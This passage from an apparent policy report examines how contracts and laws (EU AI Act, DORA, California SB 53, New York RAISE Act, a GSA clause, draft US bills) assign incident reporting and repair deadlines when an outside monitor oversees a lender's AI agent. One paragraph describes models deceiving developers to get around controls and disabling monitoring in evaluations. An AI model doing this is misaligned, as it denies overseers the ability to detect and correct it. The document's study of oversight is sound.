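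None of these provisions gives a hired monitor a duty to report or a right to learn what the client reported. The Act does give roles to other outsiders, but unlike a monitor hired by the client, they act for the public authorities or under their designation. Notified bodies, which certify some high-risk systems, can become involved in an investigation and withdraw certificates. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise the systems in its charge.

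On the wording of Article 73, the client's time to report a serious incident runs from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it, not from when the monitor does. Suppose the monitor recognises a serious incident on 1 March but holds it for its weekly report, which it sends on 8 March. The client then has until 23 March, so the authority may hear of the incident 22 days after the monitor recognised it.

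The same question arose earlier in European data protection law. A company must notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and many companies pay contractors to handle their data. In 2017 the data protection authorities' draft guidance treated a company as aware as soon as its contractor was. Under the final version, the 72 hours began when the contractor informed the company. That is tolerable because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately requires the contractor to inform the company without undue delay. The monitor probably has this duty when it reads borrowers' conversations, but only for breaches of personal data. The AI Act contains no matching duty to pass on news of a serious incident, so the lender has to include one in the contract.

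The literal reading also has limits. A company learns things through the people who act for it, so if the lender had handed its whole incident desk to the monitor, a regulator could argue that the lender knew whatever the monitor knew. That argument is weaker if the monitor only samples conversations and sends reports. The lender is in a worse position if a report sits unread in its mailbox, because it would have to persuade the regulator that it had received the report but was unaware of the contents. No court has had to decide any of this under Article 73. The safe course is for the monitor to pass on a suspected serious incident the same day, and for the lender to count its reporting deadline from when the monitor first recognised the incident.

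If the lender had bought its agent, it might also have to report in the seller's place, because Article 26(5) passes the provider's reporting duty to a deployer that cannot reach the provider. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. Another firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

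### Reports from AI developers in California and New York

The two American state laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents apply only to those developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It could bind the lender's model supplier but not the lender.

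These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers only four kinds of event. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The second is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

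That last category excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, an exception that affects evaluators inside AI laboratories. If a model disables its monitoring in a test built to tempt it into doing so, the developer has no duty to report the result. If an assessor notices the same behaviour in ordinary internal use, the developer may have to report it within 15 days. An assessor's report should therefore state what the test was designed to elicit and whether the behaviour went beyond that.

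In California, as in the EU, the assessor has no reporting duty of its own, and the reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery. But members of the public can also report to the state, so a developer that withholds a finding cannot assume the state won't learn of it, although the assessor may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build similarly powerful models. They must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and the state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with a limit of $1 million per violation in California.

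The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 started the 72 hours when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, her office said the period ran from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. An outside assessor's report might supply sufficient facts on the day it arrives, while a determination could come after weeks of internal argument. A developer can avoid a dispute over when the period began by counting from the earlier date.

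### The US government's purchasing clause

When the US government buys AI, it can write the supplier's duties into the contract and refuse to negotiate them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued clause GSAR 552.239-7001 on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a "class deviation" from the agency's usual purchasing rules, so the GSA can use it before making it a formal rule, which it plans to do after public comment.

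The clause applies when the government buys a system in which a large language model is a material feature, and when government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor's internal back-office use. When it applies, it overrides the contractor's own commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

Suppose a contractor supplies a federal loan agency with an agent like the lender's, built on a rented model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor is responsible for compliance even though it does not control the model. The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the model supplier withdraws a version, the contractor has five business days after the supplier's notice to tell the agency. It has seven days to disclose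 a material change that weakens safety limits or makes answers less truthful. Legal 500 advises contractors to write the same notice requirements into their supplier agreements.

MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a contractor has 72 hours from "actual knowledge" of a material violation of the clause, and 72 hours from discovery of a security incident that may affect government data, followed by daily updates until the incident is resolved. "Actual knowledge" favours a contractor whose supplier or monitor has not told it about a violation. "Discovery" is less clear, because the supplier may discover an incident before the contractor does. A contractor would do better to require immediate notice from both its supplier and its monitor than to rely on the difference between the two terms.

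Neither reporting deadline clearly covers false answers alone. An incident must threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, and an agent can misstate the hardship rules without doing so. If a supplier's update made the answers worse, the seven-day notice would probably apply. If the agency had supplied an out-of-date policy document, the contractor might owe no notice. The contractor only has to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy.

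The clause addresses monitoring more fully than the AI Act does. Contractors must pass relevant duties to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, or operating and monitoring the AI. A monitor that reads the loan agency's conversations could therefore have to protect the data and help the contractor report on time. A monitor that receives only technical logs may not have these duties, because the clause excludes metadata and logs from the model's covered outputs. The system must also provide an audit trail with a summary of recorded steps such as retrieval and tool use, which would help a monitor trace a wrong answer to its source.

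The clause lets the government do some of the monitor's work itself by running automated tests of the model for truthfulness and safety. The government may also suspend use at any time, but the contractor must still arrange the repair.

### Outsourced technology in European finance

Financial regulators have dealt with outsourcing for longer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28, a company that buys technology services remains fully responsible at all times for meeting its obligations. If the lender is an EU bank, it cannot excuse a breach to its supervisor by blaming its model supplier or its monitor.

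Article 19 of DORA also lets a financial company outsource its incident reporting, but the company stays fully responsible for it. A monitor that reports weekly would be too slow to meet the deadlines. The company must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one within a month of the intermediate report. If the lender learns of an incident at nine on Monday morning and classifies it as major at three that afternoon, the first notice is due by seven that evening.

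The law also requires certain contract terms. A technology supplier must help when an incident involves its service, either free or at a price set beforehand. For critical or important functions, the financial company must be able to inspect and audit the supplier, either itself or through a third party. The lender could appoint its monitor for this, which would give the monitor information about the model supplier that it would otherwise lack. A continuous monitoring service is probably also a technology service, in which case the lender must put similar terms in the monitor's contract and list the monitor in a register of suppliers.

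DORA was written mainly for outages and cyberattacks, and it defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a company's systems. One hundred false answers a day from an agent that is working normally would probably fall outside that definition. They might not be a serious incident under the AI Act either, even if the agent were high-risk, unless they caused serious harm or infringed borrowers' fundamental rights. The American laws plainly do not cover them. The lender may well have broken consumer credit law by misleading its borrowers, but a duty to report the fault to anyone promptly, or to repair it by a given day, may exist only if the lender and its monitor write one into their contract.

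| Duty | Holder | Can the holder delegate it? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample conversations and send findings | Whoever the contract names | Yes, if the contract allows it | Set by contract |
| Correct, withdraw or disable a high-risk system that breaches the AI Act (Article 20) | Provider | The work only | Immediately |
| Carry the provider's duties after rebranding a high-risk system (Article 25) | Company whose name is on it | Yes, by contract with the original provider | From the rebranding |
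| Monitor a high-risk system in use, suspend it if dangerous and inform others (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Monitoring work only; the decision to suspend stays with the deployer | Without undue delay; immediately for a serious incident |
| Run post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Data collection and analysis only | Throughout the system's life |
| Report a serious incident (Article 73) | Provider, or a deployer that cannot reach the provider | Preparation and filing only | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
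| Report a critical safety incident (SB 53) | Developer of a frontier model | Preparation and filing only | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Report a safety incident (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Large developer of a frontier model | Preparation and filing only | 72 hours |
| Give notice of model changes (GSA clause) | Contractor | Some duties pass to subcontractors, but the contractor stays responsible | 30 days before a material change; 7 days for one that weakens safety; 5 business days after a supplier's withdrawal notice |
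| Report violations and data incidents (GSA clause) | Contractor | Some duties pass to subcontractors, but the contractor stays responsible | 72 hours, then daily updates on incidents |
| Report a major technology incident (DORA) | Financial company | Reporting work only | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; further reports after 72 hours and one month |

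## Passing a finding to a named owner

A contract can require the monitor to report a fault promptly, but the client may still do nothing about it. In 2013, the American retailer Target received warnings before thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards from its network.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses. On 30 November the thieves installed software to move stolen card data out of the network, and a FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert. More alerts followed when the thieves updated their software around 2 December. Target's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. The first alerts came before any stolen card data left the network, according to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target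 Credit Card Breach* (2014). Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach only on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them.

Somebody probably did look at the warnings. According to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*, Target's finance chief told a Senate committee that security officials had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and that the company was now questioning their judgment. The committee's staff suggest that if the system raised alarms often, the team may have taken this alert for a false alarm because it had the generic name "malware.binary". FireEye's software had also identified the servers the stolen data would go to, and that would have been much harder to dismiss.

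Target ran the detection software itself, and its team could have deleted the thieves' software. An outside monitor can only persuade someone at the client to act, so how it words the finding and who receives it matter even more.

In the NIST report AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026), people who work on AI monitoring describe similar gaps. One workshop attendee said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Another did not know whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the same route as a security weakness. Attendees also wanted organisations to decide in advance which thresholds would trigger a correction or review. Rao and colleagues also reviewed research that describes fragmented reporting, with no central body to receive reports. The attendees' remarks come from the organisers' notes, so they don't show how common these problems are.

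### What the finding should contain

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms and schemes for reporting flaws or incidents in AI systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that fixing a problem requires knowing the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, which can determine the applicable law. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

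Reporters want short forms, while recipients want enough detail to judge urgency and reproduce the fault. Longpre and colleagues' form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, though they have not yet measured whether it speeds up the response. The lender is paying its monitor, so it can ask for a longer form than a volunteer might be willing to finish. The monitor might send the following finding after reading 30 hardship conversations a day for three days.

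| Part | Sample finding for the lender |
|---|---|
| Summary | The agent is giving borrowers false information about hardship payments. In the worst cases it tells them that postponed instalments carry no interest. |
| Examples | Fifteen conversations, listed by number and time. In nine, the agent says there is no interest, which contradicts the hardship policy. In six, it omits the lender's review of the arrangement after three months. |
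| System version | Agent release 41, web chat, in service since Monday 2 March. The log gives the version of the rented model. |
| Estimated rate | 15 of 90 hardship conversations sampled from 2 to 4 March, or one in six. The true rate is probably between 10% and 26%. The monitor found no false answers in 210 such conversations the week before. |
| Affected users | About 100 borrowers a day, or 300 so far. The monitor can identify only the 15 in its sample. |
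| Severity level | Serious, the second of four levels, because borrowers may take on costs they do not expect. |
| Confidence | High that the nine answers about interest are false. Moderate that the six omissions mislead borrowers. Low about the cause, though the timing points to release 41. |
| What the monitor could not see | The agent's instructions, account details that the lender removed from the logs, and phone calls in which staff may have corrected the answer. |

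The summary comes first because Target's team may have dismissed an alert with an uninformative name. The list of conversation numbers lets the lender open the originals in its own system, so no one has to email details of borrowers' financial difficulties.

The owner can use the range beside the rate to judge how far to trust it. After one day, with five false answers out of 30, the true number could plausibly have been between about 45 and 200 a day. Three days of reading narrows this to between about 60 and 155. Waiting for the better estimate would leave another 200 borrowers with false answers, so the monitor should send the finding on the first day and update the figures later. One attendee at the NIST workshops complained that people largely neglect to record uncertainty in monitoring. A manager who receives "one in six" without a range and later counts one in ten may conclude that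 the monitor is careless.

Without the last row, the owner might assume that the monitor had checked the agent's instructions and found nothing wrong, or that all 300 borrowers still believe what the agent told them. The finding should also record whether the lender may forward it to the model supplier, since a fault in a rented model may affect the supplier's other customers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when several models could have the same weakness.

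### The person who receives it

The contract should name one person to receive findings. At the lender this could be the head of digital customer service, who runs the agent. That person needs a deputy with the same powers, because the agent also answers borrowers at weekends and during the head's holidays.

The owner must be able to take hardship questions away from the agent, restore an older version or switch the agent off without asking permission. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists clear authority to take disruptive actions, such as disabling an application, among the conditions for effective incident response. The owner at the lender does not manage the credit policy team, which writes the hardship rules, so the lender should also let the owner block the agent's access to a document until that team corrects it.

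The owner needs a budget as well as the authority to act. If staff take over all 600 daily hardship conversations and each lasts 15 minutes, the lender needs 150 hours of work a day, or about 20 people. An owner who has to apply for that budget after the finding arrives may leave the agent running in the meantime. A senior officer above the owner should be able to settle disagreements between teams and overrule the owner. It helps if that officer's bonus does not depend on how much the agent saves.

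People also change jobs. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends keeping responsibility assigned without gaps through system updates, handovers and reorganisations. The lender could do this by keeping the old owner responsible until the new one has confirmed the change to the monitor.

Sending a finding to one named person works better than sending it to a shared mailbox, where each reader can assume that another will reply and perhaps none of them has any power over the agent. The mailbox is more useful for a second copy, kept as a record.

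A finding could go to the security team, which already handles alerts round the clock, but that team usually cannot change the product and may not regard a wrong answer as its business. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of template contract terms by Bridge, Costales and colleagues for companies that buy AI, defines an "AI Security Incident" through events such as attacks on the model, theft of its weights and leaks of customer data. It puts the rate of invented answers in a separate exhibit on service levels. A security team that used this definition could reasonably close the lender's finding as outside its remit. *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), a law firm article published by Legal 500, warns of a similar gap in data breach procedures, which may not cover a customer-facing system that gives out harmful false information. It advises companies to decide beforehand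 when such a problem needs legal escalation, what evidence to preserve and whether to suspend the system.

### The named safety officer in English health care

Health care in England has required a named person for years. Two NHS standards cover digital health tools, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that use the tools. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the manufacturer and the organisation using the tool must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician who assesses the risks and documents how they have been reduced.

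Many organisations lack those documents. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports on freedom of information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations, of which 204 replied. Of the tools with usable data, 17.3% had the documents that both standards require and 70.1% had none. These figures cover all kinds of digital tools, many of them old, and some organisations used narrower definitions than the standards do. A missing document does not prove that a tool is unsafe, but the results show that requiring a named officer has not been enough to get even the documents completed.

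The officer's position may be part of the reason. Oskrochi and colleagues write from experience that officers often have to challenge senior decision makers, typically after only 9 to 12 hours of training. The standards make top management accountable for the tools, so an officer can object to a tool without having the power to withdraw it. Nobody monitors compliance centrally. The study did not test any of these explanations. Organisations also mentioned poor purchasing practices and confusion about which tools the standards cover.

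NHS England is revising both standards. Its focus groups wanted them to stay mandatory, with clearer consequences for ignoring them and rules for AI, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Health organisations currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, but changes to the law allow future versions to bind these organisations and their suppliers more strictly. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that a national commission has recommended that contracts clearly allocate responsibilities between manufacturers and the organisations that use their AI. The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

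The lender should make the person who controls the agent the owner of each finding. However, that person has reasons to play down the agent's faults that an independent safety officer would not have. The lender can offset this by sending a copy of every serious finding to someone outside the product team, such as the head of risk.

### From delivery to escalation

The monitor sends the finding to the owner and the deputy through a channel that records the time, and also phones them if the finding is serious. An automatic receipt shows only that a computer accepted the message, so the owner should acknowledge it personally and name the person who is working on it. The owner can acknowledge a finding without agreeing with it, because otherwise a disputed finding might get no answer.

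The owner then accepts the proposed severity level or disputes it in writing. If the lender disputes the six omissions, whoever wrote the hardship policy can settle the dispute, but the owner does not have to wait for that. Without those six, the agent still gave false information in nine of 90 conversations, or about 60 a day, and borrowers still risk unexpected interest. If the severity level is the same with or without the six, the lender should restrict the agent before the dispute is settled.

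If the owner does not acknowledge the finding, disputes it without giving reasons, or accepts it and then does nothing, the monitor takes it to the senior officer. The contract should give the monitor that officer's contact details and the right to use them. Otherwise, an account manager at the monitor who wants to keep the lender's business may hesitate to contact the officer. If the senior officer also fails to act, the monitor would have to look for help outside the client, and it needs different rights to do that.

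Staff at the client may also disagree about whose job the repair is. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* recommends an escalation procedure for unclear or disputed responsibilities. At the lender, the senior officer could assign the work to the AI team or the credit policy team the same day, and reassign it if that choice proves wrong. Legal 500 also advises keeping records of escalation decisions, which would show later who knew about the fault and what they decided.

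### Who decides a disputed severity level

When the parties disagree about the severity level, the contract could let the monitor decide, let the client decide or refer the dispute to a third person.

The monitor can decide quickly and does not pay for the repair, so it has less reason to choose a low level. However, it knows less about the lender's business and may not know, for example, that staff phone every borrower before a hardship arrangement begins and correct any misunderstanding. It also does not pay when the lender moves 20 people to hardship conversations unnecessarily. It may choose high levels to protect itself from blame, or low ones because the lender can cancel its contract.

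The client knows its customers and policies, and remains legally responsible for the system. But a lower severity level gives it more time to fix a fault and saves it money. A client can also get the level wrong without wanting to hide anything. Target's security officials had strong reason to prevent a theft and still seem to have misjudged the warnings.

A third person, such as an outside expert or a senior officer with no stake in the product, can weigh both sides. But it is hard to find someone who understands both AI systems and hardship rules and is available on a Saturday. If the lender waits three days for a ruling, the agent gives another 300 false answers.

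Combining the rules works better. The monitor's level takes effect immediately, and the client can ask a third person to lower it but follows the higher level until that person decides. The lender pays for a few days of extra staff if the monitor was wrong, but a few hundred borrowers avoid false answers about their debts if it was right.

The monitor would control only the finding's level and the response time attached to it. The lender would still choose how to respond, and its senior officer could sign a risk acceptance and leave the agent running. These limits address the main objection, that an outsider would gain too much power over the client's business. The monitor should be able to attach its disagreement to a risk acceptance.

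### How many findings an owner can handle

An owner who receives too many weak findings may start to ignore all of them, which the Senate committee's staff suspected had happened with Target's team. Suppose the monitor's classifier catches 90 of the lender's 100 false hardship answers a day and wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,900 conversations. It would flag 488 conversations a day, and 398 of them, more than 80%, would contain no fault. The contract should therefore require a person at the monitor to confirm a fault before reporting it. At two minutes each, checking all 488 would take about 16 hours a day, so the monitor would have to check a sample.

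Confirmed faults can also overwhelm an owner. If the monitor sent a separate finding for each false answer in its daily sample, the owner would receive about 35 a week. If reading the examples, consulting the credit policy team and replying took three hours per finding, the owner would need 105 hours a week. The monitor can instead send one finding and update the count of false answers, which would take the owner about three hours in total. An owner who can spare one day a week could then deal properly with two or three new findings. The three hours are a guess, which the parties can replace with the time the first few findings take.

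The contract can limit how often the monitor interrupts the owner. The monitor can collect minor findings in a weekly list and report serious ones immediately. The parties can also set a threshold, such as one false answer in a hundred sampled conversations, below which the monitor records a fault but does not send a finding. The threshold should not apply to faults that are serious even if they happen only once, such as showing one borrower another borrower's account.

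A limit on the number of findings is riskier, because a finding it excludes may be the most important one. If the parties want a limit, it should cover only minor findings, and reaching it should lead to a meeting. The monitor should keep a list of every finding it held back, which the lender can read at any time.

A fine for each false alarm would be a mistake, especially if the lender decides what counts as one. The monitor would then report only faults it expected the lender to admit. The monitor and the lender should instead review the rejected findings together every few months and adjust the classifier or the definitions. If the owner is overloaded because most of the findings are correct, the lender should add staff to handle them or give the agent fewer tasks.

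## Setting response deadlines

Suppose the contract has one deadline, and the lender must fix a serious fault within 14 days. The lender could leave the agent running until the fourteenth day and still comply. A short formula gives the cost:

people affected = faults per day × (days to detect + days from notice until harm stops)

If the monitor takes three days to confirm the hardship fault and send its finding, and the lender then takes 14 days to repair it, the agent misinforms 100 × (3 + 14) = 1,700 borrowers. If the lender passes hardship questions to its staff one day after notice, the total is 100 × (3 + 1) = 400, which is 1,300 fewer, even though the repair still takes 14 days.

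The formula is rough because it assumes a steady rate and counts a borrower twice if she asks on two different days. The monitor's three-day sample only narrowed the rate to between about 60 and 155 a day, so the 1,700 could be anything from about 1,000 to 2,600. The formula also leaves out how much each borrower loses.

Even so, it shows that a day's delay by the monitor harms borrowers as much as a day's delay by the lender. If the monitor had saved the finding for a weekly report, it might have added six more days of delay, during which the agent would have misinformed another 600 borrowers.

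### Four clocks

A contract can set separate deadlines for acknowledging a finding, limiting the harm, repairing the fault and checking the repair. Each deadline needs rules for when its clock starts, pauses and restarts.

| Clock | Starts | Pauses | Starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | When the finding reaches the owner's agreed channel | Outside working hours, for the two lowest levels only | When the monitor raises the severity level |
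| Interim measure | At the same moment | Never | When the monitor shows that the measure is not working |
| Repair | At the same moment | While the lender waits for something only another company can supply, if the interim measure is working | When a check fails, for a short fixed period |
| Check | When the lender reports that the repair is live and identifies the new version | While the lender has not supplied the logs | After each new repair |

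The lender's three deadlines are all counted from when the finding arrives. If the deadline for the interim measure were counted from acknowledgement instead, an owner who took two days to reply would have two more days to put the measure in place, and another 200 borrowers would get false answers in that time. Disputing the severity level doesn't pause the deadlines either, because the monitor's level applies until a third person lowers it.

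It is fair to pause the repair deadline if the monitor has not sent the conversations it promised, or if the model supplier has not answered a request. But the pause should last only while the interim measure is working. Otherwise, the supplier's delay would harm borrowers.

The client should get less time to correct a failed repair than it had for the first attempt. Suppose the lender changes the prompt on day 13, and on day 18 the monitor reports that the agent still gives false answers. A new 14-day deadline would fall on day 32, and the lender could gain more time with every poor repair. Five more days, to day 23, should be enough to correct a prompt.

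The fourth deadline limits how long the monitor can take to check a repair. Handling the hardship conversations with staff takes the lender about 150 staff hours a day, so a monitor that takes ten days to check a repair instead of five adds 750 hours.

The contract also needs a deadline for the lender to contact the 400 borrowers who already have false information, because none of the other deadlines helps them. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident keep running even when the contract's deadlines are paused.

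### Working back from a limit on harm

The parties can turn the formula around to find a deadline. They first agree how many people a fault of a given kind may affect, and then calculate how long the client has:

days from notice = limit on people affected ÷ faults per day − days to detect

The lender may decide to accept at most 500 borrowers receiving false information about what they owe. If the fault affects 100 borrowers a day and began three days before the monitor sent its finding, the lender has 500 ÷ 100 − 3 = 2 days to respond. At 155 a day, the top of the monitor's range, it has about five hours. At 200 a day, the fault would have passed the limit before the monitor sent its finding, so the lender should restrict the agent at once. At ten a day, it has 47 days.

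By the same calculation, if the monitor reads enough conversations to report the fault after one day instead of three, the lender has four days to respond instead of two. A client that wants longer deadlines can pay for the monitor to read more conversations.

The lender might set its four severity levels like this.

| Level | Kind of fault | Limit on borrowers affected | Acknowledge | Interim measure | Repair | Check |
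|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | One case can do lasting harm, such as showing a borrower someone else's account | As few as possible | 1 hour | 4 hours | 7 days | 2 days |
| Serious | Borrowers may lose money | 500 | 4 hours | 1 day | 14 days | 5 days |
| Moderate | Borrowers lose time or need a correction | 1,000 | 1 working day | 7 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Minor | Answers are accurate but clumsy | 10,000 | 5 working days | None | 90 days | Next routine sample |

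The deadlines fit a fault that affects 100 borrowers a day and takes three days to detect. At that rate, a serious fault affects 400 borrowers before the interim measure is in place, a moderate fault affects 1,000, and a minor fault affects 9,300 before it is repaired. Faults that affect more borrowers each day need a faster response. For example, a moderate fault that affects 400 borrowers a day passes its limit of 1,000 before the monitor has reported it, so the contract should reclassify it as serious.

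The formula does not set the limits, so somebody has to choose them. One way is to compare the borrowers' losses with the cost of the interim measure. If staff time costs €20 an hour, having staff take over the hardship conversations costs the lender €3,000 a day. With 100 false answers a day, the measure saves borrowers more than it costs the lender once the average false answer costs a borrower more than €30, before counting distress or legal claims. Unexpected interest on a postponed instalment could easily exceed that. But the borrowers' losses may never show up in the lender's accounts, so its head of risk is better placed to set the limits than the manager whose budget pays for the staff.

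### The timetable in the federal discussion draft

Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set a series of deadlines for AI developers and their assurers. It covers developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess, at least every six months, how well they control catastrophic risks.

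If, between assessments, the IVO decides that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it has seven days to send the government a supplemental report. Seven days after that, the developer must send the government a response, together with the IVO's signed opinion on whether the developer's actions and plans are adequate. The developer must give the IVO a written account of what it has done within 21 days of the supplemental report.

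Regular assessments follow a slower timetable. The developer has 30 days from the end of the audit to send the government a post-audit report, which includes its response and the IVO's signed opinion. The developer then has up to 14 days to give the IVO a further account of its actions.

Both accounts cover the actions the developer has taken, "if any", so a developer that reported on day 21 that it had done nothing would have met the deadline. The draft sets a deadline for reporting, but no date by which a developer must remove a fault or even restrict the model while it works on one.

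The draft would not cover the lender, but applying its timetable to the hardship fault shows the difference. The fault runs for three days before the monitor confirms it, seven more before the supplemental report is due, and another 21 before the account of actions is due. At 100 borrowers a day, the lender could let 3,100 borrowers receive false answers over those 31 days without missing a deadline.

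One reason to write the law this way is that a government cannot easily say how long it should take to remove a dangerous ability from a model that nobody has built yet. The signed opinion also puts pressure on the developer, since the regulator would learn within two weeks of the IVO's decision if the IVO thought the response inadequate. And the draft leaves room for stricter rules. The government would have to write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, and it could order an extra assessment to check whether the developer had carried out the IVO's recommendations.

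However, the draft's penalties of up to $1 million a day do not cover the supplemental reports. A developer that ignored the 7-day and 21-day deadlines would probably risk only a court order to comply, while one that sent a post-audit report late could be fined.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved these provisions into a separate U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), and changed the timetable.

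| Step | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| IVO sends supplemental report | 7 days after it decides that an earlier conclusion no longer holds | The same |
| Developer describes its actions and plans | 7 days after the supplemental report, to the government | 7 days after receiving the report, to the IVO |
| IVO signs its opinion | Within the same 7 days | 7 days after receiving the description |
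| Government receives response and opinion | With the response | 21 days after the developer receives the report |
| Developer accounts for what it has done | 21 days after the supplemental report, to the IVO | No date |
| Follow-up to a regular assessment | Post-audit report in 30 days, further account 14 days later | Description in 14 days, IVO's opinion 7 days later, report to the government by day 30 |

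The new version is more workable in one respect than the June draft, which required the developer to write its response and the IVO to judge it in the same week. A developer that finished on the sixth day would have left its IVO one day. The penalties now cover all the developer's deadlines in the table.

The bill is weaker in another respect, because a developer can describe the action it "intends to take" and faces no later deadline for showing that it did so. The bill also covers fewer companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development would need an IVO. The bill adds a government power to suspend a model, but only when the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

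Neither text is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the parts of the original package could be combined for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep their own stricter laws, but a week later there was still no bill text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026).

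Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI legislation before then, Obernolte says in Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). After that, Democrats will control Congress while a Republican remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain. A client and monitor drawing up a contract now could borrow the IVO's signed opinion from these bills, but they need to add their own deadlines for restricting and repairing the system.

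### Ninety days in software security

Software security has long used deadlines for outsiders' findings. Like an outside monitor, a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's program cannot repair it. Researchers usually tell the software's maker privately, then publish the details after a fixed period, whether or not the maker has released a patch.

The best-known deadline is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied since 2014. It is a custom, not a law. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University set a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaw reports from researchers, allows 120 days.

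A 90-day deadline would be far too long for the lender. At 100 false answers a day, the agent would give 100 × (3 + 90) = 9,300. Project Zero can wait because a flaw that few people know about may harm nobody before it is fixed, and early publication would help attackers. The hardship fault harms borrowers every day, even if nobody publishes it. It is more like a flaw that attackers are already using, for which Project Zero gives the maker only seven days.

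Project Zero also found that one company's patch could take a long time to reach users of another company's products. In 2025 it began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the maker and product but leaves out the technical details. Companies that build on that product then know that a patch is coming. The lender depends on its model supplier in the same way, so a repair inside the model helps borrowers only once the lender starts using the new version.

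The US government's rules for its own computers resemble a contract between a monitor and a client. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans civilian agencies' internet-facing systems from outside and reports the flaws it finds. A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days from the report to repair a critical flaw. In 2019 CISA shortened this to 15 days, and set 30 days for flaws one severity level lower. It also started the count on the day the scan first detected the flaw, so any delay in reporting leaves the agency less time for repairs. That may be acceptable when the scanner is a government body that reports on a regular schedule, but a private client would be right to insist that the count start when it is notified.

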